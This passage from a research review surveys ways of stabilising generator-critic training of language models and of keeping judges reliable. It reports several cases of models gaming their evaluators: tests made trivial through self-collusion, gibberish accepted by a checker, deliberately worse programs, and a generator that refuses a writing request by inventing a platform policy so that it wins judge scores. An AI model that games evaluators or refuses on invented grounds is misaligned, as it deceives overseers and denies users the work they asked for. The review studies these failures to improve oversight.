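Short runs may end before instability appears. Code-A1 trained for 111 steps, whereas the swings that Cai and colleagues saw began after about 300. Steps in different experiments aren't equivalent, but a run shorter than one full cycle can't reveal the cycle. Most of the steady runs also used some remedy, such as a store of old answers or a limit on the critic's strength. These runs are evidence that developers can manage the instability, and Damani and colleagues say their own engineering reduced it without eliminating it.

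Fluctuations during training matter less when the developer can measure the quality of the work. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, a generator that wrote grant texts repeatedly got worse at fooling the critic, but it recovered each time and at several points did better than the leading models used for comparison. A developer with a reliable measure of quality could keep the best version. When nobody can check the work, as Kenton and colleagues point out, there is no easy way to choose a version, so the developer has to rely on training to converge on a good one.

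## Replaying past failures and other ways to steady training

If training makes a model forget, one remedy is to test it again on what it used to get wrong. In Code-A1, Wang and colleagues do this with a file called the Mistake Book. For each programming problem, the file lists tests that earlier programs failed and how many times programs failed each one. When the problem comes up again, the generator's new programs have to pass these old tests as well as the critic's new ones.

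### One test in the Mistake Book

Take threeSum, where the faulty program listed the same set of numbers twice. The rules below are Code-A1's, but the counts are invented.

When the problem first comes up, the generator writes eight programs and the critic writes tests for each. Suppose the critic writes the test with the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 for three of the programs, and all three fail it. The test enters the Mistake Book with a count of 3.

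Training uses 256 of the 9,688 problems at each step, so threeSum returns about 37 steps later. The training program retrieves the old test and runs all eight new programs on it. Each failure adds one to the count and each pass subtracts one, so if five programs fail and three pass, the count rises to 5. On the next visit, all eight programs pass, the count reaches zero, and the training program deletes the test. (This is the rule in the paper's appendix. The main text describes a simpler one, which removes a test once the programs pass it.)

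Once a problem has old tests, the generator's reward is

½ × share of old tests passed + ½ × average share of new tests passed

A program that passes 90% of the new tests but only 30% of the old ones therefore earns a reward of 0.6. The old tests count for half of the reward, no matter how few there are. The critic writes 40 new tests for each program, so if all of them are usable, each new test is worth 1/80 of it. If the Mistake Book has only one test for that problem, that test is worth 1/2, or forty times as much.

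Deleting mastered tests keeps the Mistake Book focused on bugs the generator still makes, but a deleted test can't catch a bug that comes back. Training went through the problems only three times, so if the training program deletes a test after the generator passes it on the second visit, the test is missing on the third. The count delays some deletions, but the Mistake Book still seems better suited to fixing bugs than to preventing their return.

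### What changed without it

Wang and colleagues repeated the training of their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, without the Mistake Book.

| Measure | With the Mistake Book | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 72.69 | 69.66 |
| MBPP+ | 63.33 | 63.94 |
| BigCodeBench | 34.82 | 33.73 |
| Average of the three | 56.95 | 55.78 |
| Critic's combined test score | 7.14 | 6.99 |

Most of the drop in the average comes from HumanEval+, where three points equal about five problems. Without replay, the average is also below the 56.23 scored by the generator trained on the dataset's own tests, so Code-A1's small advantage at this size depends on the Mistake Book. The critic's tests became slightly less accurate and caught slightly more planted bugs.

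These scores come from the end of training and don't directly measure cycling or forgetting. Replay also couldn't begin until step 38, when problems started to return, so it could affect only 74 of the run's 111 steps. That may be too few to show whether replay prevents cycling.

Wang and colleagues also tracked how many tests entered and left the Mistake Book. Deletions surged after step 38, and additions and deletions then converged, which they interpret as movement toward an equilibrium. But a test could not leave until its problem came up again, so the schedule alone would produce a surge. Equal additions and deletions mean only that the Mistake Book has stopped growing, which would also happen if the generator kept replacing old bugs with new ones.

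Replay might help even a generator that forgets nothing, because it adds difficult tests to the reward. To separate this effect from the prevention of forgetting, researchers could keep the deleted tests and run them on later programs from generators trained with and without the Mistake Book. If replay works by preventing forgetting, the generator trained without it should fail more of the tests that its own earlier programs had passed.

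### Playing against the past

In fictitious play, a related method from game theory, each player responds to everything its opponent has done so far. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes fictitious self-play, the version used to train AI agents, in which an agent trains against a uniform mixture of its earlier versions. More generally, developers can keep a league of frozen past opponents. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) sets up such a league for a wind farm's controller, which faces a randomly chosen past adversary in each training episode. The alternative, which the paper calls an arms race, is to train each new controller only against the latest adversary.

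Rock-paper-scissors shows why the mixture helps. Suppose the first player always plays rock, and each new player picks the move that does best against all the earlier players combined, keeping the previous player's move in a tie. This produces one rock player, then three paper players, six scissors players, nine rock players, and so on. Each run is longer than the last because each new move must be played more times to outweigh the longer history before the best reply changes.

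Meanwhile, the mix of moves in the history approaches equal shares of rock, paper and scissors, so a player gains less and less by changing moves. The best reply wins every game against the first player alone. Against the first 10 players, its wins exceed its losses by 30% of the games played, and against the first 109, by only 8%. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) gives the same reason for training against an opponent's whole history, which can prevent cycles in games of this type.

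In this example, only the mixture settles. The newest player still always plays one move and is easy to beat, which is a problem for a developer who wants to use the newest model. A language-model critic can do better, because training on a mixture of padded answers and answers with invented citations rewards it for detecting both. If the critic has the capacity to learn both skills, the generator then gains nothing by returning to padding.

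After 100 rounds, the newest opponent makes up only 1% of a uniform mixture of opponents, so the player is slow to learn about new tricks. Giving recent opponents more weight speeds up this learning, but the player then trains less and less against old ones.

Another problem is that the player wastes many games on opponents it can easily beat. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a solution called prioritized fictitious self-play. If x is the player's chance of beating a past opponent, the developer can choose that opponent with a probability proportional to

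(1 − x)^p or x(1 − x)

If a player beats one opponent 30% of the time and another 90% of the time, the first rule with p = 2 picks the harder opponent 49 times as often as the easier one. The second rule picks the harder one only about 2.3 times as often. It also never picks an opponent that always wins, which is useful with training algorithms such as GRPO that learn nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

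The Mistake Book is closer to the first rule, since it retrieves the tests with the most failures. However, it stores old tests rather than the critics that wrote them, which a league would keep. A frozen critic could read a new program and write a new test for it, whereas an old test always checks the same input. But critics take up much more space than tests, which are one line of text each. At two bytes per parameter, a critic with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of Code-A1's 111 steps would take about 1.5 terabytes.

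### Replay for the critic

Replay can also keep the critic from forgetting flaws in the generator's earlier answers. The most direct evidence that replay steadies training comes from an experiment by Cai and colleagues, who saw severe swings when their critic trained only on the latest answers. Their full method draws half of the critic's examples from a store of all earlier answers.

Damani and colleagues kept two stores of the generator's outputs. One holds the most recent outputs, and the other holds an approximately uniform random sample of all outputs since training began. In each batch of the critic's training data, half of the generator's outputs come from one store and half from the other, so the critic can learn about a new trick quickly while still seeing old ones.

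It is hard to tell how much the stores contributed, because the main comparisons varied what the critic read and how its score entered the reward, not the stores. On a bug-fixing task, the full method raised the share of correct repairs from 50% to 65% and kept the repairs small, but training on unit tests alone raised that share about as much.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) measured replay more directly, though without opposed rewards. The model graded its own answers against a checklist of requirements, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. Without safeguards, the grading became too lenient, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

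To prevent this, they trained the model's grading on examples with known labels and penalized it for approving items in answers that had failed overall. After 100 steps, the score was 75.56%. Adding replayed examples from the model's own recent answers raised it to 76.27%, and taking eight votes on each item instead of three raised it to 77.02%. Replay thus added about 0.7 points, equivalent to four of the test's 541 prompts. The safeguards helped, but 100 steps are too few to tell whether they would have prevented the decline over 400.

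The replayed examples had no known labels, so the training program labeled them using the model's own votes. With eight votes, it stored an item as satisfied if at least six were "yes" and as unsatisfied if at most three were. It left out items with four or five "yes" votes. The threshold for approval was stricter because wrong approvals were the main danger.

In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) used past failures to add a second evaluator. Their generator wrote coding puzzles for training another model, and a puzzle counted as useful if that model solved it in one to three of eight attempts. Running the attempts is slow, so a small classifier predicted the result and supplied the reward. The generator learned to exploit the classifier by writing mostly puzzles about sorting.

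The researchers then collected valid puzzles that the classifier had wrongly scored as useful and trained a second classifier to recognize them. The generator's reward for a valid puzzle became the lower of the two scores.

| Training | Useful puzzles | Share on the most common topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 31.8% |
| One classifier | 20.0% | 73.5% |
| Lower score of two ordinary classifiers | 17.3% | 68.5% |
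| Lower score, with one trained on past mistakes | 15.3% | 32.1% |

Replaying past mistakes restored the variety of topics but eliminated about half the gain in useful puzzles. Using a second ordinary classifier hardly restored any variety. The replay result comes from a single run, so the exact figures could change, but the difference in variety is large.

When Wolf and colleagues used the second classifier as the only source of reward, the generator wrote easy puzzles about manipulating text, and only 1.8% were useful. A classifier trained to avoid one failure may measure little else about quality, so past failures work better as a constraint on the original reward than as a replacement for it.

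### Pausing, warm-up and gating

Developers can also control when each player learns. Damani and colleagues updated their critic only when its accuracy on the latest outputs was below 80%. Above that level, the critic stayed frozen while the generator kept learning, until the generator had improved enough to bring the critic's accuracy back down.

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the opposite rule. Its evaluator predicts whether an answer will be correct, and if it gets too poor at ranking successes above failures, it receives extra training before the generator is updated again. The rules differ because an evaluator that only predicts success needs to keep up with the generator, whereas a critic with opposed rewards can also get too far ahead.

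Pausing is harder to apply to a critic that looks for flaws. Damani and colleagues knew which texts people had written, so they could measure their critic's accuracy. A developer who relies on a judge and has no ground truth would have only the critic's win rate. If 90% of the generator's outputs are flawed, a perfect critic should win 90% of the time, and a rule that pauses it at 80% would stop it from reaching that level. A pause also doesn't weaken a critic that is already too strong, so the generator can catch up only if some of its attempts still succeed.

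A warm-up can steady the start of training. Damani and colleagues trained only the critic for the first 20 steps, because its scoring layer was new and its early scores would have meant little. Wang and colleagues first trained their critic to imitate tests from the dataset so that it would use the right format. Too long a warm-up could instead put the critic too far ahead of the model it supervises early in training.

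Gating limits the damage an unstable critic can do. In the method by Damani and colleagues, the generator's reward is the critic's score multiplied by 1 if the output passes an independent check and by 0 if it doesn't. However much the critic's scoring changes, an output that fails the check can't get a higher reward than one that passes. The critic also trains only on outputs that pass, so it can't score well just by recognizing obvious errors.

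Multiplying matters most when the check has a loophole, as in the arithmetic puzzles where the model could edit the test file. Suppose a cheating answer passes the check and gets 0.05 from the critic, while an honest but wrong answer fails the check and gets 0.6 from the critic. Adding the check and the critic's score gives the cheating answer a reward of 1.05 and the honest one 0.6. Multiplying them gives the cheating answer only 0.05, which leaves the model little incentive to cheat. Damani and colleagues found that adding and multiplying worked about equally well for bug fixing, but that multiplying did much better on the puzzles.

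Code-A1 has another way to avoid training steps from which the critic learns nothing. For each problem, the critic learns only from the eight test suites for the program whose suites earned the most varied rewards. This also keeps the amount of training data equal for the two players.

### Stale failures and false objections

Stored outputs come from earlier versions of the generator. If a store holds the latest 10,000 outputs and receives 1,000 per step, the critic learns from a mixture of the last ten versions. This helps against cycling, but some of the critic's training goes to mistakes that the current generator no longer makes. The evaluator in the DynamicRubric experiments sometimes got worse when it trained further on old outputs.

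False objections are a more serious problem, because the rule for deleting mastered failures tends to keep them. Suppose a store has 100 objections, 5 of them false, and the generator fixes 90% of the real flaws. About 10 real objections and all 5 false ones remain, so the false share rises from 5% to about a third. Correct work can't satisfy a false objection, so the rule deletes it only if the generator learns to make the mistake that does.

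In Code-A1, the effect of a false test on training depends on how the eight programs for a problem differ. If all of them fail the test, their rewards fall by the same amount, so the comparison between them doesn't change. If one program passes because it makes the same mistake as the test, it gains an advantage over the correct programs. When the false test is the only old test for the problem, that advantage is half the maximum reward.

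Code-A1 largely avoids this by taking every expected output from a reference solution, but that solution may be wrong too. The paper's sample of the Mistake Book includes a test, with a failure count of 10, that expects can_rearrange_to_palindrome to return "False" for "aaa", which is already a palindrome. The function's second argument may impose a condition that makes "False" correct, but a faulty reference solution would produce the same kind of entry.

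Wrong verdicts are likely to be more common when a judge is the arbiter. A developer could have a better judge reconsider old objections, or delete them after a fixed time. Storing only verdicts backed by a clear majority of votes, as Dash and colleagues did, removes some random errors, but it doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake in every vote.

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) measured how much wrong labels can hurt training. They trained a small model to write Python programs, using a reward model that predicted how well each program would do on its tests. With a frozen reward model, the programs' actual test score rose to 0.617 and then fell to 0.063. In two other runs, they updated the reward model every 25 steps on a tenth of the recent programs. The final score was 0.397 when the labels came from running the programs, and 0.288 when they came from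 a language-model judge, whose estimates were off by 0.32 on average.

Each figure comes from one run, and the reward model was deliberately simple. Still, updating on the judge's labels was much better than not updating, though the judge's errors eliminated about a third of the improvement. In that experiment, the researchers could discover this loss by running the programs.

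## One model in both roles, collusion and shared blind spots

Replay and pausing help only if the generator and the critic really compete. That is less certain in self-play, where one model plays both roles and the prompt determines which. Self-play is attractive because the developer trains and stores one model instead of two, and skill gained in one role may carry over to the other. But both rewards act on the same parameters, so the model might earn the most reward by criticizing its own output leniently.

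### When easy tests pay

This could happen under Code-A1's rewards. Suppose the critic makes its tests easier on a problem with no old tests, and the pass rate rises by ten points. The generator gains 0.10, while the critic loses only 0.05 because the other half of its reward depends on validity. Two kinds of test suite from the earlier example compare as follows.

| Suite | Validity | Pass rate | Critic's reward | Generator's reward | Total |
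|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| Trivial tests | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

A separate critic earns more with the good tests, but a single model trained on the two roles' total reward earns more with the trivial ones. Wang and colleagues call this self-collusion and give it as their reason for training two models. In a constant-sum game, the total is the same whatever the model does, so the model gains nothing by going easy, but training on the total would also teach it nothing.

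Developers don't have to add the rewards together, though. GRPO can compare programs with other programs and tests with other tests, so that an easy test gets no credit for the program's success. Collusion would then have to arise less directly, for example if training on programs happened to change how the model writes tests, or if a capable model worked out that it was playing against itself. Collusion doesn't seem inevitable, since Kenton and colleagues reduced reward hacking with a single model in both roles.

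### Letting the critic see the work

One precaution is to hide the program from the critic and show it only the problem, but then the critic can't aim at the program's particular mistakes. In the threeSum example, a critic that reads the program can see that it doesn't skip repeated numbers and can write a list full of them. A critic that sees only the problem has to guess which of many possible mistakes the program makes. Wang and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for self-play, because a critic that sees the program can collude with the model that wrote it, while a critic that doesn't see it writes generic tests.

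Wang and colleagues' self-play baseline used one model in both roles, with a critic that could not see the program. Code-A1, which uses two models and lets the critic read the program, had a higher average score at every model size: 56.95 against 55.88 for the smallest, 66.15 against 64.67 for the middle size, and 70.72 against 70.39 for the largest. But the two setups differ in both the number of models and what the critic sees. In another experiment with the smallest models, Wang and colleagues kept two models and hid the program from the critic. The generator's score on HumanEval+ fell from 72.69 to 68.66, a loss of six or seven problems out of 164, and its average fell from 56.95 to 55.00.

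| Average score, smallest models | Critic reads the program | Critic sees only the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | 56.95 | 55.00 |
| One model in both roles | Not reported | 55.88 |

With a blind critic, two models did slightly worse than one. Code-A1's advantage therefore seems to come from letting the critic read the program, and there is no evidence in these figures that separate parameters help by themselves. The differences are about a point, and the set-ups differ in other ways, so the ranking of the two blind versions could easily change in another run.

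The experiments didn't test the combination where collusion should appear, so they give a reason to avoid it but don't measure how much collusion occurs. It is also unclear how much protection hiding the program gives, since a critic that can't see the program can still write a test that almost any program would pass. The self-play critic that couldn't see the program didn't drift towards such tests. Its combined test score rose from 3.63 to 6.76, close to the 7.14 of Code-A1's critic, which suggests that the pull towards easy tests was weak in this kind of training.

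### CURE and ACE

Two other systems use a shared model and a blind critic, but change what the rewards depend on. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, CURE. The generator's reward counts only the tests that came with the dataset, so the critic can't raise that reward by writing easy tests.

The critic's reward depends on how well its test separates right programs from wrong ones. The model writes 16 programs for a problem, and the dataset's tests sort them into right and wrong. If every right program passes the critic's test, the critic earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. If any right program fails the test, the critic loses a point for each wrong program that passes. Suppose six programs are right and ten are wrong. A test that all six right programs pass and seven wrong ones fail earns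 7, and a trivial test that every program passes earns 0. If a right program fails the test and four wrong ones pass, the critic earns −4. The two roles' rewards aren't opposed, because the critic gains nothing when a correct program fails.

After training, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters wrote correct tests 37.8 percentage points more often on average, and their programs were correct 5.3 points more often. The researchers also tried rewarding the critic for any test that all the correct programs passed. Incorrect programs then passed valid tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward.

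CURE needs the dataset's tests but no reference solutions. Once trained, the critic could replace those tests. Tests written by a 4-billion-parameter CURE model served as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model, which improved about as much as it did with the dataset's tests. The smaller model was the better programmer even before CURE training, solving 74.5% of the problems on one benchmark against 33.5% for the larger model. The result therefore doesn't show a weak model supervising a strong one.

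*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) shares most parameters between the generator and critic but gives each its own small set of extra weights. The critic writes inputs without expected outputs. An input counts as good if it makes some of 16 programs crash or run too long while others finish normally. It counts as bad if every program finishes, and ACE discards it as probably invalid if none does. The generator then learns to imitate at most two of the 16 programs, chosen from those that pass at least 80% of the dataset's tests and survive at least 30% of the critic's inputs.

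This avoids the problem of wrong expected outputs, but the critic can expose only crashes and endless loops. The faulty threeSum program lists a set twice without crashing, so ACE would depend on the dataset's tests to catch it. Huang and colleagues also warn that the generator could learn to hide its failures by adding code that suppresses errors.

ACE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on competition problems from 41.7% to 46.7%. Replacing the trained critic's inputs with ones from an untrained test writer lowered the score by about four points. The second result is harder to interpret, because the full method scored only 34.8% in that experiment, on what appears to be the same benchmark.

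Comparisons between the systems don't show which arrangement is best. Huang and colleagues report that ACE beats CURE, but they measured CURE's 4-billion-parameter model at 33.3% on a benchmark where CURE's developers measured 89.5%. Code-A1's 3-billion-parameter generator outscored CURE's 7-billion-parameter one, 66.15 to 64.33, but Code-A1's generator started from a model specialized in code, as the Code-A1 paper acknowledges.

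### Writing worse programs because they are easier to judge

A model that both writes and judges can also make its judging easier by making its own work worse. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and score them in pairs. The model should score a program near 1 if it passes the dataset's tests and near 0 if it fails. The reward for each score is 1 minus its error, or 0 if the error is above 0.2, and the reward for the pair is the average of the two.

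Two empty programs are easy to score. The model gives both 0 and earns the full reward of 1. A correct program paired with a plausible wrong one is harder to score. If the model gives both 0.9, it earns 0.9 for the correct program and nothing for the wrong one, an average of 0.45. On a hard problem, the model seldom writes a correct program anyway, so by giving up it loses little reward as the generator and gains a lot as the scorer. Singh and colleagues warn that the generator may therefore drift towards empty or obviously wrong programs.

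To prevent this, they train the model's scoring only on pairs that include at least one correct program, so two empty programs earn nothing. A correct program paired with an empty one is still easy to score, so the rule limits the incentive without removing it.

The limit of 0.2 on the error prevents another kind of collapse. Without it, the model could give every program a score of 0.5 and always earn 0.5 without distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones.

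With these rules, sharing parameters seems to have helped. The jointly trained model solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems at the first attempt than a model trained only to write programs, depending on the benchmark, even though half of its training attempts went to scoring.

CURE, ACE and V1 all use the dataset's tests to decide which programs the generator should learn from. This gives the two roles little opportunity to collude, but it can't be done for work that nobody can check.

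### Collusion and shared error

If the critic raises no objection to the faulty threeSum program, training may have taught it to ignore a flaw it can detect, which is collusion. Or the model may treat the repeated set as correct in both roles, which is shared error. The rewards look the same in both cases, but changing the incentives helps only with collusion. Giving the generator and critic separate parameters may not fix shared error. In Code-A1, the two start as copies of one model, so they probably begin with the same misconceptions.

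A developer could try to distinguish collusion from shared error by asking the critic about the same program outside the game, where it has nothing to gain by staying silent. Collusion is the more likely explanation if the critic now reports the flaw, and shared error is more likely if it still approves the program.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how much damage shared error can do. A 4-billion-parameter model answered grade-school math problems, then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training favored the answers it accepted over the ones it rejected. There was no critic, and nothing in the reward discouraged acceptance. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20.

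The answers also misled judges that were not rewarded based on the outcome, so this may not be just a model learning to grade itself leniently. Zhou showed the wrong answers from before and after training to a larger model from the same family, Qwen, and to judges from two other families, Llama and Gemma.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
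| Qwen, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| One from each family, all must agree | 44% | 55% |

The final row uses the smallest Qwen model. After training, the three judges unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with about 47% if they had erred independently. These figures come from the mildest of three runs, and the average for the panel was 65%.

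Large effects were possible because Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so a model that is usually right has less room to mislead the judge. When the model could reason and was right about 84% of the time, the gap was only 0.09. With a Gemma model in both roles, the pass rate rose in three of five runs.

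The judges knew enough to do better, but they shared a weakness in how they read plausible answers. Working alone, the smallest Qwen model solved 93% of the problems. When told to recompute the answer before judging, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2% of them.

Having the judge commit to an answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, this helped the larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse, because its own solutions were mostly wrong.

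### Do different model families help?

Zhou's panel accepted 55% of wrong answers, compared with 91% when the model judged itself. But the Llama judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two judges made almost no difference. A panel helped more on programs from a model that hadn't trained against any judge, accepting 16% of the wrong programs, compared with 26% for its strictest member.

Training against a panel removed much of the benefit. When all three families had to accept an answer for it to earn a reward, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which took no part in training, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

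Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges from different families overlap. Nine judges from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, their votes are worth about as much as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

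Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but people often disagree about these questions, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable interpretations. Models share errors on other questions too. Kohli cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that on some benchmarks, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and specialized grading models. Language-model judges repeated nearly all of one grading model's confident errors.

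The evidence for mixing model families comes from reviewers that had to find flaws. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%.

The gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one, because the mixed pair didn't find significantly more errors than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A lighter model from Google did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also had no raw outputs for the same-model reviews, so those reviews are hard to verify.

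Song's result is still compatible with Kohli's, because variety among models affects voting and flaw-finding differently. A judge that notices a flaw is outvoted if most of the others miss it. One critic's valid objection is enough if the arbiter can confirm it, so a second critic helps whenever it finds a flaw the first one missed. In Song's data, two reviews by the same model shared 52% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. Mixing model families therefore looks more promising for critics than for judges, although each extra critic also gives the arbiter more false alarms to reject.

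## Training before a weaker judge and how each side games it

Extra critics help only if the arbiter can tell good objections from bad ones. When the arbiter is a judge, training works against that ability because it rewards both players for convincing the judge, whether or not they are right. The judge is usually frozen, so both players can exploit any weakness it starts with throughout training.

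### What generators learn from a fixed judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far generators can game a judge when there is no critic. The study used ordinary requests, such as short essays, where no program can check the answer. It treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller models to imitate its scores, which ran from 0 to 9. Some of these small judges reasoned before scoring, and others gave a score straight away. Each generator trained against one small judge, and the large model then scored its answers to 1,000 new requests.

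The judges that scored straight away produced the usual reward hacking. Most generators eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although it took longer with the larger ones.

With the judges that reasoned, the large model's scores kept rising, and they climbed quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The high scores did not reflect good answers. Asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed, one generator refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade it to write text. It then wrote a fake end-of-response line, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy banning the request. It did this consistently in the hundred or so answers the researchers inspected.

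The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the generator's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the 8-billion-parameter generator ahead of Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues rewrote GPT-4.1's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but the trick still worked. A developer who audited this training with a stronger judge such as GPT-4.1 would have concluded that it was going well.

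Testing the judges beforehand gave little warning that generators would learn to game them. One judge with 14 billion parameters scored responses without reasoning first, using written criteria for each request. Its agreement with the large model was 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, slightly above the best reasoning judge's 89.3. Generators trained against this judge still ended up with lower scores from the large model.

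Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar mismatch even when the judge was given the correct answer. They trained a generator on math problems and first checked its final answers with a rule-based program. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they can reject a right one in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". So they had a small language model recheck the rejected answers, which raised the generator's average score on math benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

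They then trained the small model to be a better checker. On a fixed set of answers, the share of right answers it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and a smaller share of its approvals were wrong. But after about 450 rounds of training against this checker, the generator began submitting a lone "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the checker accepted. The reward rose sharply while real accuracy collapsed. Even the best version of the generator from that run scored only 55.6.

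A checker that gave its verdict without writing any reasoning resisted these tricks, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. Huang and colleagues suggest that a generator can manipulate a checker's written reasoning. Reasoning could still help judges with harder tasks such as rating an essay, which takes much more thought than comparing a short answer with a known one.

### An early experiment with debaters

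*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave early evidence that an opponent can help a judge. In debates over multiple-choice questions about short stories, one debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Both debaters were copies of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and training rewarded them for raising the judge's confidence in their side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had adjusted to match human verdicts.

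Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The researchers also trained a model to argue alone for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. As this model became more persuasive, the judge became no more accurate. Before it was adjusted, the judge tended to believe lone advocates, agreeing with them 72% of the time.

The debaters couldn't choose which answer to defend, so the experiment measured how well a judge picks between two given answers. It couldn't show whether a generator's own answers would improve. Also, the debaters' advantage over the judge came from having access to the story, whereas scalable oversight has to deal with an advantage in ability.

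### The experiment at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues let the generator write its own answers and gave the players no information hidden from the judge. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the frozen judge. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a developer's next model might overtake the older model that supervises it.

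The generator and the critic reason in private, and the judge sees only what they write afterward. The judge gives eight verdicts on the final answer, and these determine how the reward is split between the generator and the critic, as described earlier.

To train both roles at once, the training program randomly picks either the solver or the critic to train on each problem. To train the critic, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it, and the program compares the critiques. To train the solver, the model writes several solutions, each with one critique, and the program compares the solutions. About half of each batch therefore trains each role.

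| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or about 45%, though this figure is rough because there was only one run with known answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that the critic's peak is truly higher at 99.87%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

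After the peak, accuracy fell without a critic even as the reward kept rising, whereas with a critic it levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. This difference matters more than the peaks in the table, which the researchers could identify only because they had the answers. The 72.6% figure therefore overstates how well the method without a critic works.

### Measuring whether the judge still works

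The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let a be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, b the wrong answers it accepts, c the right answers it rejects, and d the wrong answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose a generator gets 75 of 100 problems right throughout training but learns to persuade the judge.

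| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 22 |
| Generator's average reward | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Judge's accuracy | 85% | 77% |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The judge's accuracy falls only slightly because most of the answers are right. The MCC more than halves, reflecting how little the reward now depends on correctness, and it reaches zero exactly when the signal p − f does. In the experiment, the MCC declined steadily without a critic and stayed level for much longer with one.

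Some of this stability may come from slower learning. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solutions, so the generator had less chance to find the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps. Training without a critic at the lower learning rate would separate the critic's effect from that of slower learning.

To test for the cycling mentioned earlier, Kenton and colleagues used opponents from 5% of the run earlier and 5% later. The generator kept improving against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through the run, and the critic against a fixed generator until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently. This is reassuring, because players that were still chasing each other would probably have kept gaining on recent opponents. The test is less informative about forgetting, which would show up most clearly against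 much older opponents.

Several other remedies failed. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the generator hacked it faster than before. Making the generator write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell quickly. In preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than having no critic, so the researchers concluded that the critic must learn alongside the generator. A frozen critic did remove many false claims from biographies in RLAC, but there a validator settled the disputes. Kenton and colleagues also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by selecting the best of many samples and found that optimizing the critic added little.

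### How the generator wins when nobody objects

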